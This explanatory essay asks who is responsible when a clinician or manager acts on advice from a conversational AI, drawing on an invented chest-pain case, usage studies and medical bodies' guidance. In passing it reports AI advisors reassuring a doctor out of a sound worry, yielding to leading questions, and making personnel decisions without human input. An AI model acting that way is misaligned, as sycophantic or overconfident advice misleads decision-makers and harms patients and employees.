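# Who is responsible for a decision made after a conversation with an AI advisor

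## What changes when advice comes as a conversation

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends a course of action and leaves the choice to a person. Hospitals, banks and employers have used such systems for decades. Most of the older ones are single-output tools, which take in a fixed set of facts about a case and return one score, label or recommendation, sometimes with a fixed explanation. Some newer ones are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. A doctor can describe a patient to one, ask for an explanation, object, add a detail she forgot and get a new answer. A system that gives advice over several such exchanges is an interactive AI advisor.

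When a decision that follows such an exchange does harm, the decision-maker, the person with the authority to make the final choice, might be responsible. Responsibility might also fall on the maker, the company that developed the system, or the deployer, the hospital or employer that put it to use. People disagreed about who was responsible even when the advice was a single number. A conversation makes the question harder because it changes both what the decision-maker contributes and what she can know.

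### One patient, two kinds of advice

In an invented case, a man of 54 comes to an emergency department one evening with chest pain. His heart tracing is normal, and so is his first blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle over several hours. The doctor on duty must decide whether to keep him or send him home. The hospital's software takes his age, the tracing, the blood result and a few other entries from his record and shows her a low risk score. She sends him home. During the night he has a heart attack, which he survives with permanent damage to his heart. His severe pain had begun less than an hour before the nurse drew blood, too early for troponin to show. The nurse had written down when the pain began, but the doctor had not read the notes. A second blood test a few hours later would probably have caught the problem.

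Now suppose the hospital gives her a language model instead of the score. She types in his age, the normal tracing, the normal troponin, a history of acid reflux and "pain since the afternoon", and asks whether he can go home. The model rates his risk as low and recommends discharge. She asks why. It lists its reasons, including that a normal troponin several hours after the pain starts makes a heart attack unlikely. She adds that he smokes, and the model raises its estimate a little but still recommends discharge. Still uneasy, she writes in her fourth message that he looked grey when he came in. The model responds that pain and anxiety can cause that and that the test results count for more. She asks it to check its answer for mistakes, and it reaches the same conclusion with a tidier argument. In her sixth message she asks what to tell him when he leaves, and he goes home and has the same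 heart attack.

The recommendation, the decision and the harm are the same either way. The first difference is who selects the facts. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) illustrates the limits of a single-output tool with an experimental system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system reads 48 features from the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour window. Some fluid loss never reaches the record, so the software could recommend more fluid for a patient whom any clinician at the bedside can see is waterlogged. A doctor talking to a language model can type in that the patient is waterlogged, but she can also leave it out or get it wrong. Whoever designed the chest-pain score is responsible for its lack of a field for when the pain began, while the doctor is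 responsible for the words "since the afternoon" in her conversation with the model.

Her questions shape the advice too. She asked whether he could go home, not what she might be missing. Some evidence suggests that this kind of wording and context matters. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for the public, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. The same test found it susceptible to social anchoring, which roughly means being swayed by other people's opinions included in the question. Jia and colleagues gave the same 60 written cases to OpenEvidence, a system for physicians, and found that it tended to err towards caution. So a doctor who has read about a weakness in one product can't assume that another product has it or lacks it.

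A score also stays the same when someone doubts it. The model changed its answer a little over the smoking and kept it over the grey face, but neither response showed whether the answer was right. The check she asked for used the same facts she had typed, including the wrong one. However often she repeated it, only something from outside the conversation, such as the nurse's note or a second blood test, would have exposed the error.

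The score leaves a number and the doctor's signature in the file, while the conversation leaves a transcript in which a reviewer can read what she knew, what worried her and in what order. That record could help her by showing that she took trouble over the decision, or hurt her by showing that she noticed the grey face and did not act on it.

People tend to treat systems that seem to act on their own as if they were persons. In *That's What It Told Me*, a short workshop paper from 2023, Smeddinck also suggests that conversational advisors may therefore invite users to shift responsibility onto them more than a traffic-light indicator would. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test and reports no data. The hypothesis is plausible, but people can also use a bare number as an excuse ("the score was low"), and it isn't obvious that they would be more tempted to blame a conversation.

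### Five things that "responsible" can mean

Arguments about whether the doctor is responsible often go wrong because people mean different things by "responsible". In the plainest sense, causal responsibility, a person or thing is responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about. The doctor is responsible in this sense, and so are the hospital that installed the model, the company that built it and the model itself. Causal responsibility alone doesn't justify blame, since the man's blocked artery is also a cause.

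A role duty is what a position obliges its holder to do, before anything has gone wrong. The treating doctor has to examine the patient, read the notes and decide about discharge. The hospital has to choose its tools carefully and train its staff to use them. A person can fail in a role duty without causing harm. If the man's pain had really begun at noon, leaving the note unread would have been the same lapse, but probably nobody would have noticed.

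Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act or its result. Habli and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably, as many writers do, but the case shows a reason to distinguish them. The patient may ask the doctor why she sent him home, and she owes him an answer even if it shows that she did everything right and deserves no blame.

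Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Liability and moral responsibility can each exist without the other. In many countries, the hospital would have to pay for the doctor's negligence even if its managers had done nothing wrong. A careless doctor whose patient happens to recover may deserve blame without being liable.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for moral responsibility, which Habli and colleagues trace back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the decision or act, and she must have understood well enough what she was doing and what was likely to result. Losing control through her own recklessness doesn't excuse her, and neither does ignorance that comes from negligence. The knowledge condition therefore covers what she could and should have found out, as well as what she knew.

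With the score, the doctor controls the discharge but not how the software arrives at "low", which she may have no way to inspect. Habli and colleagues accept that a clinician in her place meets both conditions for the final choice, but say she meets neither for the part of the analysis done by the software. Her workload and habitual reliance on automation also affect how she uses the score. Habli and colleagues also describe a dilemma in which the tool adds little if she takes the time to form her own opinion, but accepting its advice blindly leaves her with even less control and knowledge than before.

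Conversation seems to offer a way out of this. Questioning an advisor takes a few minutes, far less than working up the case from scratch, and is much better than accepting the advice blindly. The doctor with the language model appears to satisfy both conditions more fully than the doctor with the score, because she steered the exchange and got reasons. The second reply even included the fact on which the advice depended, the number of hours between the start of the pain and the blood test. Her ignorance is harder to excuse because she was given that fact and it was also in the notes.

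Yet the conversation also influenced her judgement. She had a sound worry about the man's colour but dropped it two messages later, without learning anything new about him. If fluent reassurance was the reason, she had less control over her judgement than the transcript suggests. These effects oppose each other, and we can't tell from the definitions which is larger. Finding out would take experiments, and the answer may well differ between systems.

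Three terms from research on automated advice help to describe what she did. Reliance is acting on the advice, whether or not it is right, and over-reliance is acting on it when it is wrong. By these definitions, the doctor over-relied on both the score and the model. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny and to discount evidence against it. A single bad outcome can't establish it, because even a careful doctor will sometimes follow wrong advice after weighing the evidence fairly. The doctor in the conversation is hard to classify because she did scrutinise the answer, but almost entirely by asking the system that had produced it.

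### How often doctors and managers ask

Consultations with language models are now ordinary in American medicine. The best evidence is a study in *JAMA*, which Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarised in October 2026. The study covers some 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and clinicians submitted 270 million queries, 51.9% of which concerned clinical decisions. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to spot a mistake.

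The French-language commentary *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that such out-of-field questions make up 35% to 88% of the total, depending on the specialty, and that doctors asked about treatment (33.1%) far more often than diagnosis (13.9%). Most published tests of these tools, however, cover diagnosis and exam questions. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the study measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor what happened to patients. It is still hard to find a better count of use, because this one is based on logs rather than memory.

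Surveys give a broader but less precise picture. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its headline figure of 81% counts "awareness or use" of AI and includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offers. 72% reported at least one actual use, up from 48% in 2024. The narrower items are more relevant here. 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that by November more than half of the physicians in a survey by Doximity were using AI daily. Doximity, an online network for doctors, has a commercial interest in the result.

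The evidence on managers is thinner, mainly because most surveys ask about AI in general. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of leaders and 36% of managers in the US used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26% of employees who don't manage anyone. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* defines "frequently" as a few times a week or more. In a 2025 survey described in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Are Companies Using Gen AI in 2025*, 82% of senior leaders at large American companies used generative AI weekly and 46% used it daily.

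Logs from the software companies confirm that managers use AI at work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that six months after the average firm adopted the business version of ChatGPT, managers and directors made up about 24% of its weekly users and executives about 10%. These are shares of users, so they don't show what fraction of managers use it, and managers sent fewer messages than their junior colleagues. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 105,000 workplace conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by kind of work. "Making decisions and solving problems" was among the users' most common goals, and Copilot tended to advise and explain. This is similar in form to the chest-pain conversation, though the data cover all kinds of staff.

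Two surveys suggest that executives and managers use AI for decisions that can have serious consequences for other people. Capgemini (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 500 top executives and found that more than half used AI to support or inform strategic decisions, mostly for research, analysis and summaries. In Resume Builder's 2025 survey, *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, six in ten managers reported relying on AI for decisions about the people under them, and 53% of the managers who used AI named ChatGPT as their main tool. More than one in five of those who used AI for such decisions frequently let it make the final decision without human input, so it was no longer acting as an advisor. Resume Builder sells services to job-seekers, so its numbers deserve some suspicion.

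Figures for general chatbot use also overstate how often people seek advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people rely on AI advisors, 87% of the 121 participants who answered a questionnaire used chatbots at least a few times a week, but only 45% asked them for advice on personal decisions that often. A similar gap probably exists at work. But hundreds of thousands of clinicians used one platform in a single month, so cases like that of the man with chest pain must be arising somewhere.

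### Three views

There are three views on who is responsible for what happened to him. The first is that the person who decides is responsible for the whole decision, whatever advice she took. The second is that the AI's makers and employers share the responsibility, because they shaped the advice and the conditions in which she took it. The third is that her responsibility should match what she contributed to the decision.

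Much of the disagreement is about whether she was entitled to defer to the model, meaning to adopt its answer because the model gave it rather than because she had checked the evidence. There is also a factual question about whether exchanges like hers tend to sharpen judgement or wear it down. Other questions are whom patients, colleagues and juries actually blame, which may not be the party that deserves it, and what the law requires of the doctor, the hospital and the model's maker. Doctors seem most anxious about the law. When the American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory steps that would make them more willing to trust and adopt AI, clear rules on liability ranked highest, with 31% putting them first.

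## The view that the person who decides answers for the whole decision

On this view, the doctor who sent home the man with chest pain is fully responsible for that decision, whether she consulted a risk score, a language model or a colleague. Holders of the view can accept that other people's mistakes contributed to the harm and that the hospital may have to pay for it. But they claim that she alone chose to discharge him, and that taking advice doesn't make the choice any less hers.

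### Why the AI system can't share the blame

Holders of this view deny that the model can deserve any blame for recommending discharge. One argument for this comes from medical ethics. Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, held that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) apply these conditions to AI systems and conclude that the systems meet none of them. A language model can process what people have written about ethics and produce a likely answer, but they argue that this only mimics moral thinking, because the model isn't conscious of anything that matters, and that more data wouldn't change this.

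Pellegrino also divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI systems help with the first two. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the third needs someone who knows the patient's values and circumstances and has publicly committed herself to the patient's good. A 1% risk of a heart attack might justify sending one man home but not another who lives alone, two hours from a hospital. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also argue that where evidence shows that a tool reduces errors, a doctor who declines to consult it without a reason fails in her duty, though she has no duty to defer to it.

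Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts instead from how language models produce text. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same question can therefore get different answers on different occasions, which looks a little like choosing. Keshet's argument that it isn't choosing runs as follows:

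1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs mental states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to recognise its actions as its own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of the features in step 2.
5. So they are not fitting subjects of moral responsibility.

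The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Keshet explains with a thermometer. A display of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the device has malfunctioned. A person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because the thought meant something to that person. Keshet classes language models with the thermometer. Randomness makes their output less predictable but doesn't give it an author. Keshet also includes models that write out their reasoning and compare several candidate answers, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside scoring rule and never recognise one reason as better than another.

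Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, will reject step 4. Keshet replies that having the right organisation doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it, but functionalists dispute exactly that, so the reply mostly restates the premise. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. It describes models that learn only to predict the next token in human text, whereas companies now also train models to generate answers and reward the better ones. A reward is not a commitment, so the conclusion may well still hold, but facts about sampling can't establish it without the philosophical argument.

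Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, also require self-awareness. They think we hold people responsible largely to prevent harm by influencing how they behave, which requires someone who can accept an act as her own. They also report a common worry among critics of artificial moral agents, that blaming the system may take responsibility away from the people who built and used it. A hospital that could record the language model as at fault would have less reason to ask why nobody read the nurse's note.

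Readers who are unsure about machine consciousness can still accept the weaker claim that a present-day model can't lose a licence or make amends to a patient. But ruling out the model leaves more people than the doctor, since Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with "human designers, deployers, users, and institutions". Anyone who thinks the doctor answers for the whole decision therefore needs a further reason for singling her out.

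### One person who owes the reasons

Their reason is that the man in the cardiac ward needs someone to explain why he was sent home. The model's maker could tell him how it performed in tests, and the hospital could tell him why it bought the product, but only the doctor can explain why she discharged him that evening. Similarly, an employee who loses a promotion after her manager discussed the candidates with a chatbot needs to put her objections to someone who could have decided otherwise and might still change the decision. She has no such person if her manager can reply that the chatbot recommended the other candidate.

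Medical teams already share decisions, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that an AI system can't simply be another member, because each person on a team can, in principle, account for her own contribution, and the others can question and overrule it. A radiologist, for example, can defend her reading of a scan. But there may be nobody who can reconstruct how an opaque system produced its contribution, so somebody has to take charge of deciding whether to use it.

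They add that a clinician who can't decline the system's advice can't sensibly be accountable for the consequences, and they note that a hospital may allow doctors to override the advice but penalise those who do. This is close to the complaint that clinicians absorb blame for other people's choices, which is part of the view that makers and employers share the responsibility. Under the present view, the doctor answers for the whole decision only if she was really free to reject the advice.

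The need for one identifiable person is a good reason to hold the person who decides accountable, but a weaker reason to blame them. A head of department, for example, can owe a family an explanation for an error she had no part in. Someone who holds this view and thinks the doctor is fully to blame, not just the right person to ask, therefore has to point to something the doctor did or failed to do.

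### What professional bodies tell doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors, comes closest to stating the view outright. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and that boards should hold her accountable for any harms. She should be ready to give a rationale if she follows the AI's recommendation, and should document her reasons if she departs from it. Following a recommendation without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

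The FSMB doesn't forbid systems too complex for anyone to understand. It expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the system reached its recommendation, and to say why following or ignoring it met the standard of care. Conversation makes it easier to appear to meet this requirement, because a language model will supply a well-written interpretation on request, whether or not it describes how the system actually reached the recommendation. The doctor in the chest-pain case could have offered a mistaken rationale based on a normal tracing and a normal troponin several hours after the pain began.

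The FSMB's policy is firm about physicians' responsibility partly because it was written for state boards, which regulate physicians and not products. Under the policy, scrutiny and accountability also increase as a tool's functions come closer to the practice of medicine. The Federation has since turned to systems that work with little or no supervision by a doctor. In May it announced a workgroup with an emphasis on these systems to draft recommendations for the boards (FSMB, 2026). *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (Landi, 2026) describes the Federation's proposals for tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions themselves.

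The General Medical Council (GMC), which sets professional standards for doctors in Britain, currently advises in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* that doctors "are responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". People involved in creating, testing and updating the technology, including developers and employers, remain responsible for those aspects once it is in use. The GMC therefore holds the doctor responsible for the whole decision but not for the whole system. This seems to me the most defensible form of the view, though it leaves open who is responsible when a fault in the system leads to the decision.

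In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. Under the same policies, insurers should disclose the clinical logic, data sources and guidelines behind an AI-assisted refusal of cover. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that they should also disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed the decision. The AMA thus expects an organisation to give reasons for its decisions, as a person would. However, Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, that the AMA's new liability framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems rather than placing it all on the doctor.

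### What trainee doctors in Germany think

Many doctors who use AI advisors seem to agree that the decision stays theirs. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) contacted 48 trainees and interviewed 17, all training as general practitioners in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Fifteen of the 17 used AI at least several times a week, most commonly ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service.

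Dreher and colleagues found a strong consensus that responsibility can't be transferred to a large language model (LLM). Eleven trainees said this directly, and 14 described the clinical decision as the physician's. The remaining six didn't necessarily disagree about responsibility, since the count includes only those who raised it. The trainees did not regard "The LLM said so" as a justification. Responsibility could conceivably be truly shared, but only if a manufacturer accepted legal liability for its system's answers.

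The same trainees also described relief. Nine used AI to check an opinion they had already formed, and one said that a general practitioner, unlike a hospital doctor, has no senior physician at hand to call. Another said that a doctor would feel "more vindicated" if the AI reached the same conclusion. Some found that this outside perspective made a decision feel easier even though their professional responsibility stayed the same, and several thought this mismatch could be misleading. Seven worried that AI support might make doctors feel less responsible or lead them to hand decisions over.

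Supporters of this view can argue that doctors who feel less responsible when a machine agrees with them need a firm rule to remind them that they still answer for the whole decision. But the same tendency is also a problem for the view, because the rule protects patients only if it makes doctors careful, and it will do that less well if a model's agreement makes them feel safe.

This is a small study of volunteers from one state, none of whom avoided AI. One of the researchers, a fellow trainee, conducted the interviews, and Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given answers they thought desirable. I think the consensus is good evidence of what young doctors believe their profession expects, but much weaker evidence of what they do at the end of a long day of seeing patients.

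### Does a conversation raise the duty of care?

A doctor in a conversation with an AI can question its advice, which she couldn't do with a bare score. Holders of the view infer that she has a greater duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming the patient. Under the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026), doctors should check the accuracy of AI output "as far as is reasonably practicable". The guidance is about AI in general, but the phrase fits the argument well because asking a question takes seconds, so more checking is practicable and the doctor has less excuse for skipping it.

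The inference holds only if the questions a user can ask tend to expose errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a doctor wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases and she challenges it every time. If it changes its advice in 6 of the 10 wrong cases and only 9 of the 90 right ones, the challenge is useful, because the advice is wrong in only 4 of the 85 cases where it stays the same, or about 5%. But if the model changes its advice in a fifth of the wrong cases and a fifth of the right ones, the advice is wrong in 8 of the 80 cases where it stays the same. That is still 10%, so the doctor has learned nothing from asking, and she is worse off if the unchanged advice has made her more confident.

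The German interviews hint that questioning an AI can expose its errors but can also mislead the user. Six trainees checked answers by questioning or arguing with the AI, while 12 compared them with guidelines and other standard sources. Nine described a false sense of security, which included models that sounded certain and admitted errors only after the user contradicted them. Such admissions show that questioning can work, but mainly for a user who already suspects the error. They are weak evidence of an error if the model would also have given way to a user who was wrong. One trainee noticed that leading questions tend to produce the answer they suggest.

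A further difficulty is that a doctor has little reason to question a system that agrees with her. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and others on "false confirmation", in which a clinician uncritically accepts an AI system's agreement with her own mistaken assessment. Estimates of how often this happens range from 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Having the system explain its output did not meaningfully reduce the problem. A doctor who asks a system "why?" usually gets an explanation, though that is not the same as a conversation.

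Whether questioning exposes errors is therefore an empirical question, and experiments that compare conversations with single outputs can help answer it. If questioning usually doesn't expose them, the doctor with the language model was hardly better able to check the advice than the doctor with the score, except for the assumption about timing in the model's second reply.

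## The view that makers and employers share the responsibility

Supporters of this view agree that the doctor who sent the man home made mistakes, but they think the model's maker and the hospital share the blame for the discharge, even if a more careful doctor would have caught the error. The maker decided how the model would respond to a worried doctor, and the hospital decided how many patients this doctor would see that evening and whether the model could read the nurse's notes.

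### Who had control, and who could have known

In *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023) base the argument on the two familiar conditions of control and knowledge. In their version, someone is responsible for a consequence if she acted freely and a reasonable person could have foreseen it. They apply both conditions to the company that made the software as well as to the doctor.

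The company acts freely, because nobody forces it to sell software to hospitals. The doctor can in principle ignore the software, but Smith and colleagues describe how difficult that can become. Suppose a national health body endorses a system, the hospital buys it and expects staff to use it, the doctor's insurer expects the same, and the patient asks for it. The doctor can still refuse, but she may have to defend her refusal to all of them. A heavy workload has a similar effect. If a manager has one afternoon to assess forty employees, and her employer has bought a chatbot for the purpose, she has little chance of doing the job without it.

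The company is also better placed to know how its system fails. It can't predict each error, but it can predict that some will occur and that some doctors will accept them. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with an experimental system, never used on patients, that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics in its training data died less often than other patients because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the system learned that asthma lowers the risk. A doctor who accepted such an estimate could send home someone who needed intensive care. The doctor should recognize the mistake, but the company should have looked for such a pattern, and Smith and colleagues think both could be responsible.

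Smith and colleagues argue that expecting the doctor to catch such errors puts her in a dilemma. The company warns her that its system makes mistakes, but sells it as able to find things that she can't. When the system disagrees with her, she may harm the patient by following it or by rejecting it, and if she can't inspect its reasoning, she can't tell which. They conclude that warning users meets only part of the company's responsibility, because the company knows that its users are imperfect.

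Supporters of this view also think the question of responsibility matters even when the hospital pays. A lawsuit can damage a doctor's career and health even if she pays nothing. And a company that never bears the cost of its errors has little reason to make its product safer than it must be to sell.

Smith and colleagues admit that this argument is strongest for opaque systems. They say their case would have "less bite" if a system could explain itself adequately to clinicians, though they doubt that complex systems ever will. A language model offers explanations, but these may not describe its reasoning accurately. The chest-pain case is still a difficulty for their argument, because the doctor could have found the error by reading the nurse's note, without seeing inside the model. If the maker shares the blame for her decision, the reason must be partly something other than opacity.

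### Crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to someone in the doctor's position. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly take the blame, however little control she had, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Smith and colleagues see an example in the marketing of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked treatments for cancer patients. An IBM consultant accurately described it as making recommendations, not decisions, but this also left the doctor to answer for the result whether or not she followed the ranking.

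Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, describe a legal counterpart. A clinician becomes a liability sink when she absorbs the liability for an AI system's recommendation, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine, although she had little say in how the system reached it. They compare her to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than one second before the first impact, too late for the driver to react, yet in a country such as the UK the driver would probably still be liable. The comparison exaggerates a doctor's helplessness, since she usually has more than a second, but she too can formally have the final say without the time or information to use it well.

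Patients have a practical reason to sue the doctor, because proving she was careless is usually cheaper than proving a defect in software that few people understand. Even if her employer pays, the claim normally depends on a finding that she was at fault. Lawton and colleagues also worry about the doctor's health, because clinicians involved in harm to a patient can suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and worse. Some recover partly by learning from what went wrong, which is harder if nobody can explain the system's advice.

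The risk depends partly on how a hospital arranges the work. Lawton and colleagues compare three arrangements, using a patient with diabetes who may need to start insulin:

- In the standard arrangement, the software reads the patient's record and recommends insulin. The clinician talks to the patient and then either accepts the recommendation or replaces it with her own decision. Nothing the patient tells her can change the software's answer.
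- In another, the software recommends nothing. It predicts what each treatment would do to, say, the patient's blood results or risk of a heart attack, and the clinician and patient discuss the predictions.
- In the most advanced arrangement, the system talks to the patient as well. It can ask what worries him about insulin, and it explains its suggestion to the clinician much as a colleague from another specialty would.

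The clinician makes the final decision in all three. But Lawton and colleagues say that when the software supplies predictions or takes part in the discussion, she should feel "much more comfortable in accepting liability", because she has real understanding and agency. The maker would remain liable for defective information, under product rules that the researchers want reformed to cover software properly. So although they warn about liability sinks, they also think a conversation can make it fairer to hold the clinician liable.

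Their argument is hard to apply to the chest-pain case, because the doctor talked to the model without the patient. The man knew when his severe pain had started and could have corrected "since the afternoon" at once if he had been part of the conversation. Without him, the doctor had a longer version of the standard arrangement. She could change the model's answer, but only by using what she already believed.

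Some of the same researchers later tested six arrangements with NHS clinicians, who held mock consultations about diabetes and childbirth with actors as patients. The AI was a prototype that only appeared to work. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports that all the clinicians and actors agreed the clinician would be liable whatever happened. They were saying what they expected, not what they thought fair, and experiments with mock juries are a better guide to whether they were right. But a doctor who expects to be blamed for a machine's errors has a good reason to turn it off, which is the outcome the researchers fear most. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, had listed being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests in the 2024 article.

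### What the maker decides about a conversation

The maker of a risk score chooses which facts go in and how much each one counts. The maker of a language model also influences how the model behaves while the doctor is deciding. The maker's training and standing instructions affect the tone of the answers, how readily the model gives way to an objection, what it retains from earlier messages, and how often it expresses doubt. Companies control these things imperfectly, but far better than the doctor does.

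Each of them could have mattered to the man with chest pain. When the doctor wrote that he looked grey, the model offered a harmless explanation in a reassuring tone. A model designed to be more cautious might have suggested that she examine him again. By her sixth message, about what to tell him when he left, they were no longer discussing the worry. A model designed to keep track of unresolved concerns could have raised it again before he went home.

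The way the model expressed doubt probably mattered most. If its answer citing the normal troponin had included a warning that the exact time the pain started was missing, and a request for that time, the doctor would have had a reason to open the nurse's notes. The maker couldn't have known about this patient, but it could certainly have foreseen that doctors would type in rough times from memory.

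How readily a model should concede when a doctor objects is harder to get right. A model that concedes too easily will endorse a doctor's mistakes, and one that rarely concedes will talk her out of sound worries. The maker can test this by running thousands of conversations about cases with known answers and counting how often an objection improves the advice. The doctor sees only her own conversations and seldom learns how they turned out. A company like OpenEvidence can also use its logs to study how clinicians phrase their questions, including those who ask only whether a patient can go home.

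The hospital makes some of these decisions too. If it had connected the model to the patient's record, the nurse's note could have corrected the doctor's mistake about the time. If it chose not to, perhaps for good privacy reasons, it could at least have told its doctors that the model would have only the information they typed.

The maker's influence over the conversation seems a better reason for sharing responsibility than opacity, because it applies even when the doctor fully understands the advice. A company whose model handles doubts badly hasn't met its duty just because the model's first answers are usually good. But influence alone isn't enough for blame. A maker that carefully tested several designs and chose the safest isn't at fault merely because one conversation went badly. Nor is the maker responsible for the doctor's failure to read the notes, whatever tone or memory it gave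 the model.

### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association's liability framework, released as an issue brief on 29 October 2026, is a version of this view. According to Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, it covers decisions and actions involving AI in care as well as failures. It gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. As Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the association objects to making doctors the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment. In the framework, the association also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, Bruce reports. These are contract terms under which one party agrees to cover another's losses,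 so a vendor could use one to pass the cost of its own errors to a customer.

Two weeks later the AMA asked for federal and state laws to the same effect. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes what it wants from each party:

- Makers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors that result when they require the use of a particular product.
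- Physicians would have to use the tools as intended, and in return the law would protect them from liability when an AI product injures a patient.

An earlier AMA policy took a similar position. According to Nashville Medical News, it assigned "all applicable liability" to anyone who mandates the use of AI and required developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

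The AMA goes further than sharing responsibility. It wants patients' claims to go to makers, and possibly to health systems that require a tool, instead of to the physician. Smith and colleagues reject a reversal in which clinicians can blame the AI every time something goes wrong. The AMA represents doctors, so it's not surprising that its proposal favors them more.

The proposal also fits a single-output tool better than a conversation. In one of the AMA's examples, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check those inputs. In the chest-pain conversation, the doctor supplied the facts herself and could have checked them.

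It is also unclear what counts as using a language model "as intended". A risk score has a fixed form, so anyone can see whether the doctor filled it in properly, but a language model accepts almost any sentence. If the maker's terms of use say that users must verify everything they type, a doctor who gives a rough time from memory has arguably misused the product and lost her protection. Bettelheim mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence terms left final medical decisions to doctors.

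The rule about required use would also miss many conversations. It would cover a doctor whose hospital makes her consult a particular model, but not one who opens a chatbot on her own phone because her department is short of staff. The second doctor's hospital may have contributed just as much to her decision by leaving her with too many patients.

### If everyone is responsible, perhaps nobody is

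The main objection to sharing responsibility is that each party can blame the others. Lobbying in the United States already looks a little like this. Doctors want protection from liability. Hospitals, Bettelheim reports, generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Each position is reasonable on its own, but each party might tell a patient that the other two are responsible.

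Lawsuits could have the same problem. Glenn Cohen, a professor at Harvard Law School quoted by Medical Brief, warns that the parties "may point to one another as the party at fault" and may already have shifted liability among themselves by contract. The patient usually has no part in those contracts and may not know they exist.

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) describe responsibility as diffused when people could plausibly attribute it to several parties and no settled arrangement determines which. Their example is a "digital tumour board", a system that scores treatment options for breast cancer using records of past decisions. Suppose the software runs correctly and the doctors interpret its scores sensibly, but the old records contain too few patients with a rare genetic predisposition, and one such patient gets the wrong treatment. It may be hard to establish what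 caused the error. Even if the cause is clear, the developers, the hospital and the doctor may all be candidates for blame, and whoever is legally responsible may not be the person who seems most at fault.

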